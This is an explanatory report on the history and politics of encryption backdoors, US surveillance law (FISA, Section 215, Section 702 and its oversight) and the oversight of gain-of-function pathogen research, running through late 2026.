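Old export-grade encryption stayed in software long after anyone needed it. In March 2015, researchers showed that an attacker on the same network could force many browsers and websites to use it, then break the weak key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable. Other researchers found a similar flaw two months later. Nobody has shown that criminals used either flaw, so the known harm is mostly the work of repairing software, which came fifteen years after the government dropped the policy.

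A more serious case involved random numbers, which computers need for making keys. In 2006 the standards bureau, by then renamed NIST, approved a random-number generator that the NSA had designed. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output. In 2013 journalists reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirmed that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had altered its firewall software, replacing a constant in the same generator with their own so that they could decrypt other people's traffic.

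NIST had relied on the NSA in 2006 for the same reason as in the 1970s: the NSA had most of the experts. The NSA improved DES through its work on the S-boxes but sabotaged the random-number generator standard. Outsiders could tell whether it had strengthened or weakened a standard only by analyzing the standard themselves.

In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other telephone companies. The hackers reached the systems for carrying out court-ordered wiretaps, which a 1994 law requires companies to support, and copied some of the information that investigators had requested. The breach shows that a system built for the police holds information that spies want. It does not prove that the 1994 law made the networks easier to enter, because the hackers apparently got in another way and then targeted the wiretap systems. That December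 a federal cybersecurity official advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, and an FBI official gave similar advice.

### The case for police access

Police and prosecutors argue that a judge can authorise a search of a house, a safe or a parcel, and that a telephone should be no different. They can also cite real cases, such as the 2019 attack in which a Saudi air force trainee killed three people at a Florida naval base. The FBI needed four months to get into his two iPhones, where it found that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda until the night before the attack.

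The best-known dispute followed the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015, in which a married couple killed fourteen people. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not his passcode, and feared that ten wrong guesses would erase the data. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other phones and that Congress should settle the question. The FBI told the court that it could not unlock the phone without Apple's help. The day before the hearing, it announced that an outside company might have a way to unlock it, and a week later it dropped the case. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked all its specialists before going to court, and that one of them had known the outside company was close to a solution. That year the FBI also admitted that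 it had greatly overcounted the locked devices it could not open.

The problem may still be real, but an agency that had every reason to believe it needed a new power twice got the facts wrong, once in court and once in a public campaign. The errors came to light because an inspector general and journalists could check its claims.

### Britain's secret orders to Apple

British ministers have a power that the FBI lacked in 2016. A law passed that year lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, explain that the notice obliges the company to remain able to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing its own encryption. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance, and the company may not disclose it without permission.

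In January 2025 the home secretary reportedly gave Apple such a notice, and the *Washington Post* revealed it on 7 February. The target was Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves the keys to most iCloud backups and photos on the user's devices, so that Apple cannot read them. Apple soon stopped offering it to new users in Britain. Liberty (2026), a campaign group that is also suing the government, cites an estimate that about 40 million people in the country use iCloud, but does not say how many had turned the setting on.

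Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the hearing secret. The judges refused, calling this a "truly extraordinary step", and their judgment, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), made public who was suing whom and roughly why.

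The policy seems to have first changed under pressure from Washington. President Trump compared the notice to something "you hear about with China", and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued another aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a new one in July 2026. Two members of Congress wrote to the judges that Apple was allowed to brief the American vice president about the matter but not Congress. When a member of the British Parliament asked about the notice in 2026, the security minister refused to confirm or deny it.

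On 19 November 2026 the tribunal itself confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The home secretary gave evidence that officials had never confirmed it and that an investigation had found no government source for the press reports. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred instead that the government had authorised the briefings, so official confirmation would tell criminals and foreign spies little they did not know. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the government produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any damage. Keenan and Basri think no British court had confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes before.

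The tribunal agreed that publishing the notice's contents, or all the evidence, would harm national security. It has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. In late November, new British users still could not turn on the setting. Apple says existing users will have to turn it off, but has set no deadline.

In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a government spokesperson replied that decisions about public safety "must be made by democratically elected governments and independent judges", not in company boardrooms. The spokesperson had a point, since no voter chose Advanced Data Protection, and Apple's design determines what the police can read as surely as a law would. But for almost two years the government would not tell voters or their representatives that there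 was a decision to discuss. British intelligence officials had argued in 2018 that the details of any such scheme would probably become public anyway.

### The European Union's negotiations

The European Union has had a similar argument mostly in public, although many details were leaked. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that could have forced services to scan encrypted messages. Opponents call it "Chat Control". According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), by late 2026 negotiators for the Commission, the member governments and the European Parliament had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. An interim law lets companies choose to scan other messages until 3 April 2028.

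The remaining dispute is about whom companies may scan and what they may look for. Parliament wants searches only of particular users, with a judge's approval (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). A leaked German cable, summarised in the Chinese-language article *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), shows that at least nine governments want companies to be allowed to scan for known and new abuse images and for adults grooming children. Spain's delegate said that a Spanish group had found more than a thousand abuse videos on TikTok. This finding is a serious argument for scanning, but not for breaking encryption if outsiders could find the videos without doing so.

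On 1 December nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urged governments to abandon scanning of people who are not suspects, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, found Parliament's negotiators too rigid and planned to bring in the leaders of Parliament's political groups. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that important points were still open.

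## Surveillance after September 2001: secret legal authority and later review

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered surveillance inside the United States that a published law appeared to forbid. He relied on legal opinions that almost nobody could read, whereas the law behind the secret British order to Apple was public.

That law was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which Congress passed after learning that several presidents had used national security as a pretext for spying on political opponents. It created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, where federal judges meet in secret and normally hear only the government's side. Officials needed an order from this court to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. In an emergency, the law let the attorney general start a wiretap at once and apply to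 the court within 24 hours. After a declaration of war, it let the president authorize wiretaps without a court order for fifteen days.

### The president's programme

On 4 October 2001 Bush signed an order that let the NSA bypass the court. The President's Surveillance Program, as officials later called it, had three parts. The NSA listened to calls and read emails between the United States and other countries if it had reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected telephone call records and internet message records in bulk. These records, called metadata, show who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

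Officials had serious reasons for wanting this power. One of the hijackers had called an al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego, and although the NSA was intercepting the house's calls, it had not realised that he was in the United States. Officials also feared another attack within weeks and thought that applications to the court took too long. These reasons do not explain why they didn't ask Congress for the power, since Congress was already writing the USA PATRIOT Act, which contained many new powers and which Bush signed on 26 October. In December 2005 Alberto Gonzales, who had been White House counsel in 2001 and was now attorney general, said that members of Congress had advised that such a law would be difficult, if not impossible, to get.

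John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote the legal opinions, arguing that FISA could not restrict the president's wartime powers. Yoo's superior did not know about the programme, and the NSA's lawyers were not allowed to read Yoo's analysis. In the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies, the Justice Department's inspector general judged it inappropriate to have relied on one lawyer whose work nobody checked. The reviewers interviewed more than 200 people, but Yoo and former attorney general John Ashcroft were among those who refused to be interviewed, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov’t Report* (2009).

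Each order expired after thirty to forty-five days unless Bush renewed it, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). Before each renewal, intelligence officials assessed the terrorist threat and the attorney general certified that the programme was lawful. Few sunset clauses set such a short limit, but everyone involved in the renewals worked for the president, and by December 2005 he had renewed the programme more than thirty times.

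The presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the program. A handful of congressional leaders also knew, but could not discuss it with their staff. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate what he had heard. He wrote the letter by hand because he could not show it to a typist, and he kept a sealed copy to prove that he had objected.

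### The Justice Department revolt of March 2004

In October 2003, Jack Goldsmith took over the office that had issued Yoo's opinions. He and a colleague, Patrick Philbin, found that the opinions did not accurately describe what the NSA was doing. They also concluded that they could not defend parts of the programme, especially the bulk collection of internet records. Just before the next renewal, Ashcroft fell seriously ill, and his deputy, James Comey, took charge of the department and refused to certify the programme.

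On 10 March 2004, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature. Ashcroft told them that he shared the doubts and that Comey now had the authority. The next day Bush renewed the programme, and Gonzales signed in place of the attorney general. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to make changes, and within weeks the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk. That July the surveillance court let the NSA resume, under a part of FISA that Congress had written for recording the numbers dialled on particular telephones.

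This dispute is the best example of internal checks working during the programme's early years. New lawyers with full access found a mistake, and the president gave way. But they succeeded because so many senior officials were ready to resign at once in an election year, and their resignations would have been hard to explain without revealing the programme. The public learned nothing about the dispute at the time, and the bulk collection of telephone records continued.

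### How nearly every phone record became "relevant"

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed the wiretapping, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. The companies that supplied telephone records grew nervous, because *USA Today* was asking about the records too. The administration therefore looked for a way to have the court compel the companies to supply them. Its lawyers chose Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI ask the court to order businesses to hand over records.

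Congress was debating that same section. In March 2006 it added an apparent safeguard that required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The public debate did not cover the administration's plan to use the section to collect nearly all the country's telephone records.

The government told the court in May that terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because the NSA could find those calls only by analysing all of it. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request on 24 May, the day after the date on the government's legal memorandum, without writing an opinion to explain why. The memorandum did not mention a separate law that barred telephone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances. Section 215 orders were not among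 them. Nobody else raised that law, and there was no opposing lawyer to do so.

The NSA kept the records for five years and used them for "contact chaining". An analyst started with a number that an NSA official had approved on "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. The analyst could retrieve every number that had been in contact with it, then repeat the step twice with the numbers retrieved. If each telephone had been in contact with a hundred others, the three steps would yield a million numbers.

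Congress extended Section 215 twice more without changing it. Before each vote the administration sent the intelligence committees a classified description of the programme, but in 2011 the House committee did not pass it on to other members, dozens of whom were new. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme but could not disclose it, warned that Americans would be stunned when they found out how the government had interpreted the law. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir."

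On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published the first document leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. It showed that the answer was false. That August, the court issued its first opinion explaining the legal basis for the programme, which it had approved seven years earlier. The government argued that Congress had endorsed its interpretation of the section by renewing it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected this argument, partly because voters cannot hold members of Congress to account for a secret interpretation.

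### The violations of 2009

In January 2009, Justice Department officials discovered at an NSA briefing that the agency had been violating the conditions of the court's approval every day since 2006. An automated "alert list" compared each day's new records with nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, of which NSA officials had approved fewer than 2,000 under the suspicion test.

The NSA said it had thought the rules applied only to "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Further checks found a second automated tool with the same fault, analysts who had searched the records without realising it, and results that other agencies could see without the required privacy protections.

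Walton no longer trusted the government to follow the court's orders, but he let the programme continue because officials had repeatedly sworn that it was vital to national security. For six months, the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it searched. In September he restored the agency's power to approve the numbers itself, under more detailed rules.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found no sign of bad faith or significant intentional misuse, and the NSA reported that none of its 275 intelligence reports had come from searching an unapproved number. The known harm to individuals was therefore small. The more serious problem was that the court had relied for almost three years on officials' inaccurate descriptions and had no means of checking them. It had also relied on the same officials for the claim that the programme was vital.

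### Testing the claim that it stopped attacks

The FBI had tested part of that claim. It sampled the tips it received from the president's programme between 2001 and 2004 and judged that 1.2 per cent had made a significant contribution, such as helping to identify a terrorist. It then reviewed the tips from August 2004 to January 2006 and found that none had made a significant contribution. The government did not release these results until 2015.

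After Snowden's leak, Alexander told Congress that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt more than fifty terrorist plots, and officials soon gave the figure as 54. That figure included cases from both the telephone records programme and Section 702, a separate programme that collected the contents of foreigners' messages. Only thirteen of the cases had a connection to the United States. In October 2013, Alexander agreed under questioning by Senator Patrick Leahy that not all 54 were plots and that the telephone records had been decisive in perhaps one or two.

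The clearest of these was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending about $8,500 to a Somali militant group. In 2020 a federal appeals court that had read the classified evidence said officials had given a misleading impression of how much the phone records contributed even to his case. The court ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal but upheld his conviction.

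The oversight board, which had also seen classified evidence, reported in January 2014 that it could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The records had sometimes given the FBI extra leads on people it already knew about or helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. Three of the five members concluded that the programme was unlawful and should end.

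Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, replied that the records might prove useful only during another large plot, when analysts would need to trace contacts quickly. This is a reasonable way to think about rare disasters, and seven quiet years can't refute it. But the same argument would justify keeping almost any database, and the programme that replaced this one tested it further.

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection under Section 215, a month after another appeals court had ruled that the section did not permit it. Telephone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for each starting number. It could then obtain that number's call records and those of the numbers in contact with it. The NSA still received more than 500 million records in 2017, from only 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the new system because some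 companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It shut the system down in early 2019.

The oversight board found in 2020 that the replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and produced fifteen intelligence reports. Two of the reports contained information that the FBI did not already have, and one of those led it to open an investigation. The Trump administration had still asked Congress to make the power permanent. Section 215 expired in March 2020 when the two houses failed to agree on a renewal. In this case a sunset clause ended a power that had lost its usefulness, but it took more than eighteen years.

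### Outside advocates and published opinions

Former judges of the surveillance court had told the board that they were comfortable hearing only government lawyers when they considered a wiretap on one person, but they thought opposing arguments would have helped them greatly with whole new programmes. The 2015 Act therefore required the court to choose at least five outside lawyers or experts with security clearances, and normally to appoint one when a case raised a new or significant question of law. The Act also required the government to review the court's important opinions for release and publish as much of them as it could.

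If these rules had existed in 2006, somebody would probably have challenged the government's interpretation of "relevant", and the public might have read the result. But a judge can decide that an advocate is unnecessary, and an advocate cannot discover a violation that the agency has not noticed or reported. Publication is also slow. The court's April 2022 opinion on the FBI's searches became public in May 2023, and the March 2026 order on which Section 702 surveillance now depends was still unpublished in early December.

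### Section 702 and the 278,000 searches

Congress created Section 702 in 2008 to give the wiretapping of international communications a legal basis. The court approves general procedures for up to a year, rather than each target. The government can then order American telephone, email and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners it reasonably believes are abroad. It had 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target corresponds with somebody in Chicago, the government also gets that person's messages to the target, and FBI agents can later search for those messages by the person's name without a warrant.

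In July 2014 the oversight board found the core of the Section 702 programme lawful and valuable. In about thirty of the cases the board examined, the surveillance had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about twenty more it had helped an existing investigation. Some of the same officials had defended both this programme and the telephone records programme in much the same terms, and outsiders could not have told which claim to believe. The board's favourable verdict deserves more weight because it had just rejected the telephone records programme.

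It was uneasy, however, about the searches for Americans, which are the source of the best-known number in the argument. Citizens for Renewing America, a conservative group, cites the court's April 2022 opinion for more than 278,000 "non-compliant" FBI queries. This figure counts searches, though people often repeat it as the number of Americans whom the FBI spied on illegally. Each search had failed the FBI's own standard, which required a search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

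One person can account for several searches, and a search can find nothing. An agent who runs a list of names can add thousands to the total at once. One agent searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, of whom only eight had links to foreign influence that met the standard. The opinion also refers to FISA information in general, which can include material from ordinary FISA wiretaps as well as Section 702. But auditors check only some of the FBI's searches, so the true number of violations may have been higher. The encyclopaedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports that the searches also included Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists and members of Congress, so the FBI was not targeting only one political side.

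In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for most such searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years with 56 changes. It wrote the FBI's new approval procedures into law and prohibited searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. It also widened the range of businesses the government can compel to help, a change that Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, described to Congress as a vast expansion of the programme's potential reach.

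The FBI's published count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI and the Justice Department themselves made most of the rules that seem to have caused the fall, after the violations emerged. But Goitein told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the actual number may be much higher. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers show. An independent body with access to the FBI's systems could help settle the disagreement, but by then the oversight board had lost most of its members.

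### The oversight board loses its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had never been a secure institution. Congress placed it inside the White House in 2004, then made it a separate agency in 2007. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, while the government was collecting telephone records in bulk. Its first full-time chairman took office a week before newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents.

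In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign and dismissed them when they refused. All three had recommended in 2023 that the FBI be required to get the surveillance court's approval for its searches for Americans. The dismissals left the board with one member, a Republican, which was too few for it to act. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued.

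The law creating the board doesn't say whether the president can remove its members. The government argued that, without a clear restriction, he could remove them as he can most executive branch officials. LeBlanc and Felten argued that Congress could not have intended to let the president fire members at will from a board that oversees the executive branch. Judge Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's violations in 2009, ruled for the members in May 2025. An appeals court suspended his ruling that July while it considered the government's appeal.

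The administration's legal argument is respectable, and a president who answers to voters has some claim to control the executive branch. But if the argument is right, the board was never a fully independent review body, even when it was criticising the NSA, because it depended on presidents choosing not to dismiss its members.

### Why surveillance continued after the law expired

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. The Brennan Center noted that President Trump, who as a candidate in 2024 had urged Congress to "kill FISA", now wanted a renewal without changes. Members of both parties insisted on a warrant requirement. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reported that Congress first extended Section 702 by ten days. Congress then extended it again, to 12 June.

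Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyal supporter who ran a housing finance agency, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Tucker (2026) reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* that attempts at another short extension failed with opposition from both parties. The law lapsed at midnight on 12 June.

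The collection of messages went on. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains why:

1. When Congress created Section 702, it provided that any order, authorisation or directive already in force when the law expired would continue until its own expiry date.
2. In March 2026, the surveillance court reportedly approved the programme for another year. The Brennan Center calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027.
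3. The government's instructions to companies under that approval also remain valid. A company that refuses can face contempt proceedings, and one that complies keeps its protection from lawsuits.

The surveillance court had accepted similar wording in 2008, when an earlier temporary law expired. Because the court approves procedures rather than individual targets, the NSA can presumably also add new targets. The public knows about the March approval only because members of Congress and their aides have mentioned it. In April, Wyden read into the record a letter in which the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish the order within fifteen days.

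Such a clause is sensible because, without it, a missed deadline in Congress could cut off the agencies' surveillance overnight, and supporters could use that prospect to force through a renewal. But the clause also lets the power continue for up to a year after a vote against renewal, and officials can choose when that year starts by applying to the court shortly before a deadline. If the court's approval expires without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

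Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, proposed an alternative. On 6 June they urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify what they would lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would closely resemble the arrangement of October 2001, except that this proposal is public.

### The renewal fight in December 2026

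In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA wrote to Congress that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the government also says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure measures how much the agencies use the programme rather than how much harm it prevents, but together with the oversight board's findings it makes a good case for keeping the collection. Most critics in Congress accept that case but want judges to approve the searches for Americans.

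Opponents of a warrant argue that the government has already obtained the messages lawfully and can read what it holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax office. However, people know they are sending their tax returns to the government. The paper also notes that the surveillance court has agreed four times that searching messages the government already holds is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In early 2025, a federal judge in New York became the first to hold, in *Hasbajrami*, that the FBI generally does need a warrant for these searches, and the case is now on appeal (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

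The practical objection is stronger. An agent who sees foreign hackers discussing an American company may want to search for the company's name in order to warn it, but no judge could issue an ordinary warrant without evidence that the company did something wrong. The proposal that tied in 2024 had exceptions for emergencies, for people who consent and for some searches about cyberattacks, which would cover many such cases but not all. If the FBI's count of about 7,400 of these searches a year is accurate, the extra work for judges looks manageable. Many uncounted searches would mean more work, but they would also be a reason for somebody outside the FBI to check them.

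The immediate dispute is over when to renew Section 702. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take their seats in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to renew the law before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that he told *The Hill* that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes cites the 2024 changes as evidence that Congress has already dealt with the abuses.

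Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. On 12 November a coalition of 27 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center, asked congressional leaders to keep surveillance out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Guariglia had already argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that Congress should either require a warrant or let the power lapse.

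Negotiators had not decided by 18 November whether the defence bill would include the renewal, and the law was still expired on 4 December. Since the existing approval seems to last until mid-March, the new Congress would have about ten weeks to debate a renewal openly before collection had to stop. The officials' warning about delay would be much more persuasive if collection had stopped in June.

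## Pathogen research after the 2001 anthrax letters: from advisers to executive bans

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations. In October, more were sent to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, but officials feared that the next attacker would choose a germ that does.

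### What the anthrax letters changed

Before the letters, a laboratory had to register with the government if it sent or received certain dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. A laboratory that only kept the agents it already had did not have to tell anyone. In June 2002 Congress required everyone who held select agents to register and everyone who handled them to pass an FBI background check. Because this was a statute with criminal penalties, it bound private companies as well as universities.

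After the letters, NIH's yearly spending on biodefence research rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion in 2003. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It also found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the overall growth or judging its risks.

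In August 2008 the FBI announced that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland for decades. Ivins had killed himself a week earlier, while prosecutors were preparing charges. Investigators suggested that his vaccine programme was failing and that one of his motives was to revive it with a scare. The case never went to trial, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

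If the FBI was right about Ivins, the response was poorly suited to the threat. The background checks looked for things like criminal convictions, and Ivins kept his access under them for several years. Biodefence money helped produce vaccines and treatments for Ebola, but the new laboratories also gave many more people the access and skills he had, which increased the risk of another attack by an insider. President Obama did not order closer checks on the reliability of people working with the most dangerous agents until 2010, after the FBI had closed the case.

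### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

The letters also made biologists worry about dual-use research, whose results could be used for good or harm. In 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* describes it as a committee of up to 25 voting members, from microbiologists to law enforcement specialists. The board advises the government when asked but cannot forbid anything.

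Its hardest case came in the autumn of 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily. Each team made a laboratory strain that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

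The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this advice on in December and promised to find a way to give the full papers to people who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on such experiments, but it lasted a year.

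Several people then disputed who had the right to decide:

- Fouchier and two colleagues questioned in *Science* whether one country should dominate a discussion that affected the whole world. Countries with outbreaks had supplied virus samples, and under a 2011 agreement they expected to share in what scientists learned from them.
- The World Health Organization called a meeting of 22 people in February, most of them flu specialists and among them Fouchier and Kawaoka. It favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.
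- The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. He thought this was censorship but applied, and got the licence in April.

On 30 March the American board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. Some of its reasons were good. The revised papers made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, contrary to what many people had assumed from early reports, and officials had presented evidence that the results would help laboratories watch for dangerous strains. Another reason, unrelated to the danger, was that the government had found no legal way to give the full papers only to selected people, so redaction would have kept the details from health officials as well.

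Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. NIH had funded the experiments, and it also ran the board and helped choose who briefed it. These overlapping roles don't show that the second vote was wrong, but outsiders could not check either vote until the papers appeared, and by then nobody could take the information back.

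The dispute also showed that reviewing a finished paper comes too late, since the strains already existed and dozens of people had seen the results. The day before the votes, the government told its agencies to check the projects they funded for such work before anyone wrote it up.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 committee

Laboratory accidents in 2014 moved the decision to the White House. In June, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revealed it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July, NIH announced it had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, and the CDC admitted it had accidentally sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and other scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic germs until someone had properly weighed the risks and benefits. Their fears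 had some basis, since the SARS virus had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, infecting nine people and killing one.

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped paying for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function experiments give a germ new or stronger abilities, but the pause covered only those likely to make the three viruses more harmful or more contagious. It stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. At the same time, the administration set out a way to end the pause by ordering a study of risks and benefits and asking the biosecurity board to recommend rules based on it.

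NIH still decided which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 its staff questioned a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. According to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an NIH committee let the work continue, relying largely on EcoHealth's assurances. U.S. Right to Know, which published the account, is a campaign group that has long criticised this research, but it bases the account on NIH's emails. The origin of covid-19 is still disputed, but NIH says the viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that causes the disease to have been its source.

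In December 2017 the Trump administration lifted the pause and introduced a review framework. If a funding agency such as NIH thought a proposal could reasonably be expected to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, it sent the proposal to a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services. The committee advised the agency, which then decided whether to fund the research.

By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. The first two continued the bird flu work, and the public learned of their approval when *Science* reported it in February 2019. The department did not name the committee's members or publish its reasoning. Some secrecy was justified because reviews discuss unpublished science and possible misuse, but that did not require hiding who the reviewers were.

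Outsiders could not tell whether three reviews in five years meant that dangerous proposals were rare or that NIH seldom referred them. In 2022 the government asked the biosecurity board to examine the framework. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reported that some of the advisers found it vague and secretive. The Congressional Research Service (2022) suggested that Congress consider a single policy for all federal agencies.

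The Biden administration wrote a policy itself in May 2024. It covered more germs and more kinds of experiment, and gave universities a year to prepare. But it left agencies like NIH to decide which experiments needed the stricter review (the policy is reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-376*). Reason (2025) pointed out that independent oversight outside the department that pays for the research would need an act of Congress.

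### The order that came a day early

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which replaced it. The order declared no emergency and relied on the president's control over federal spending. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH cancelled preparations for the 2024 policy, refused new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told scientists to look for such work in their own laboratories.

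The order set a 120-day deadline for a replacement, which fell in early September 2025. The White House approved one on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Meanwhile, NIH had paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. Some of the others used no live germs and studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses.

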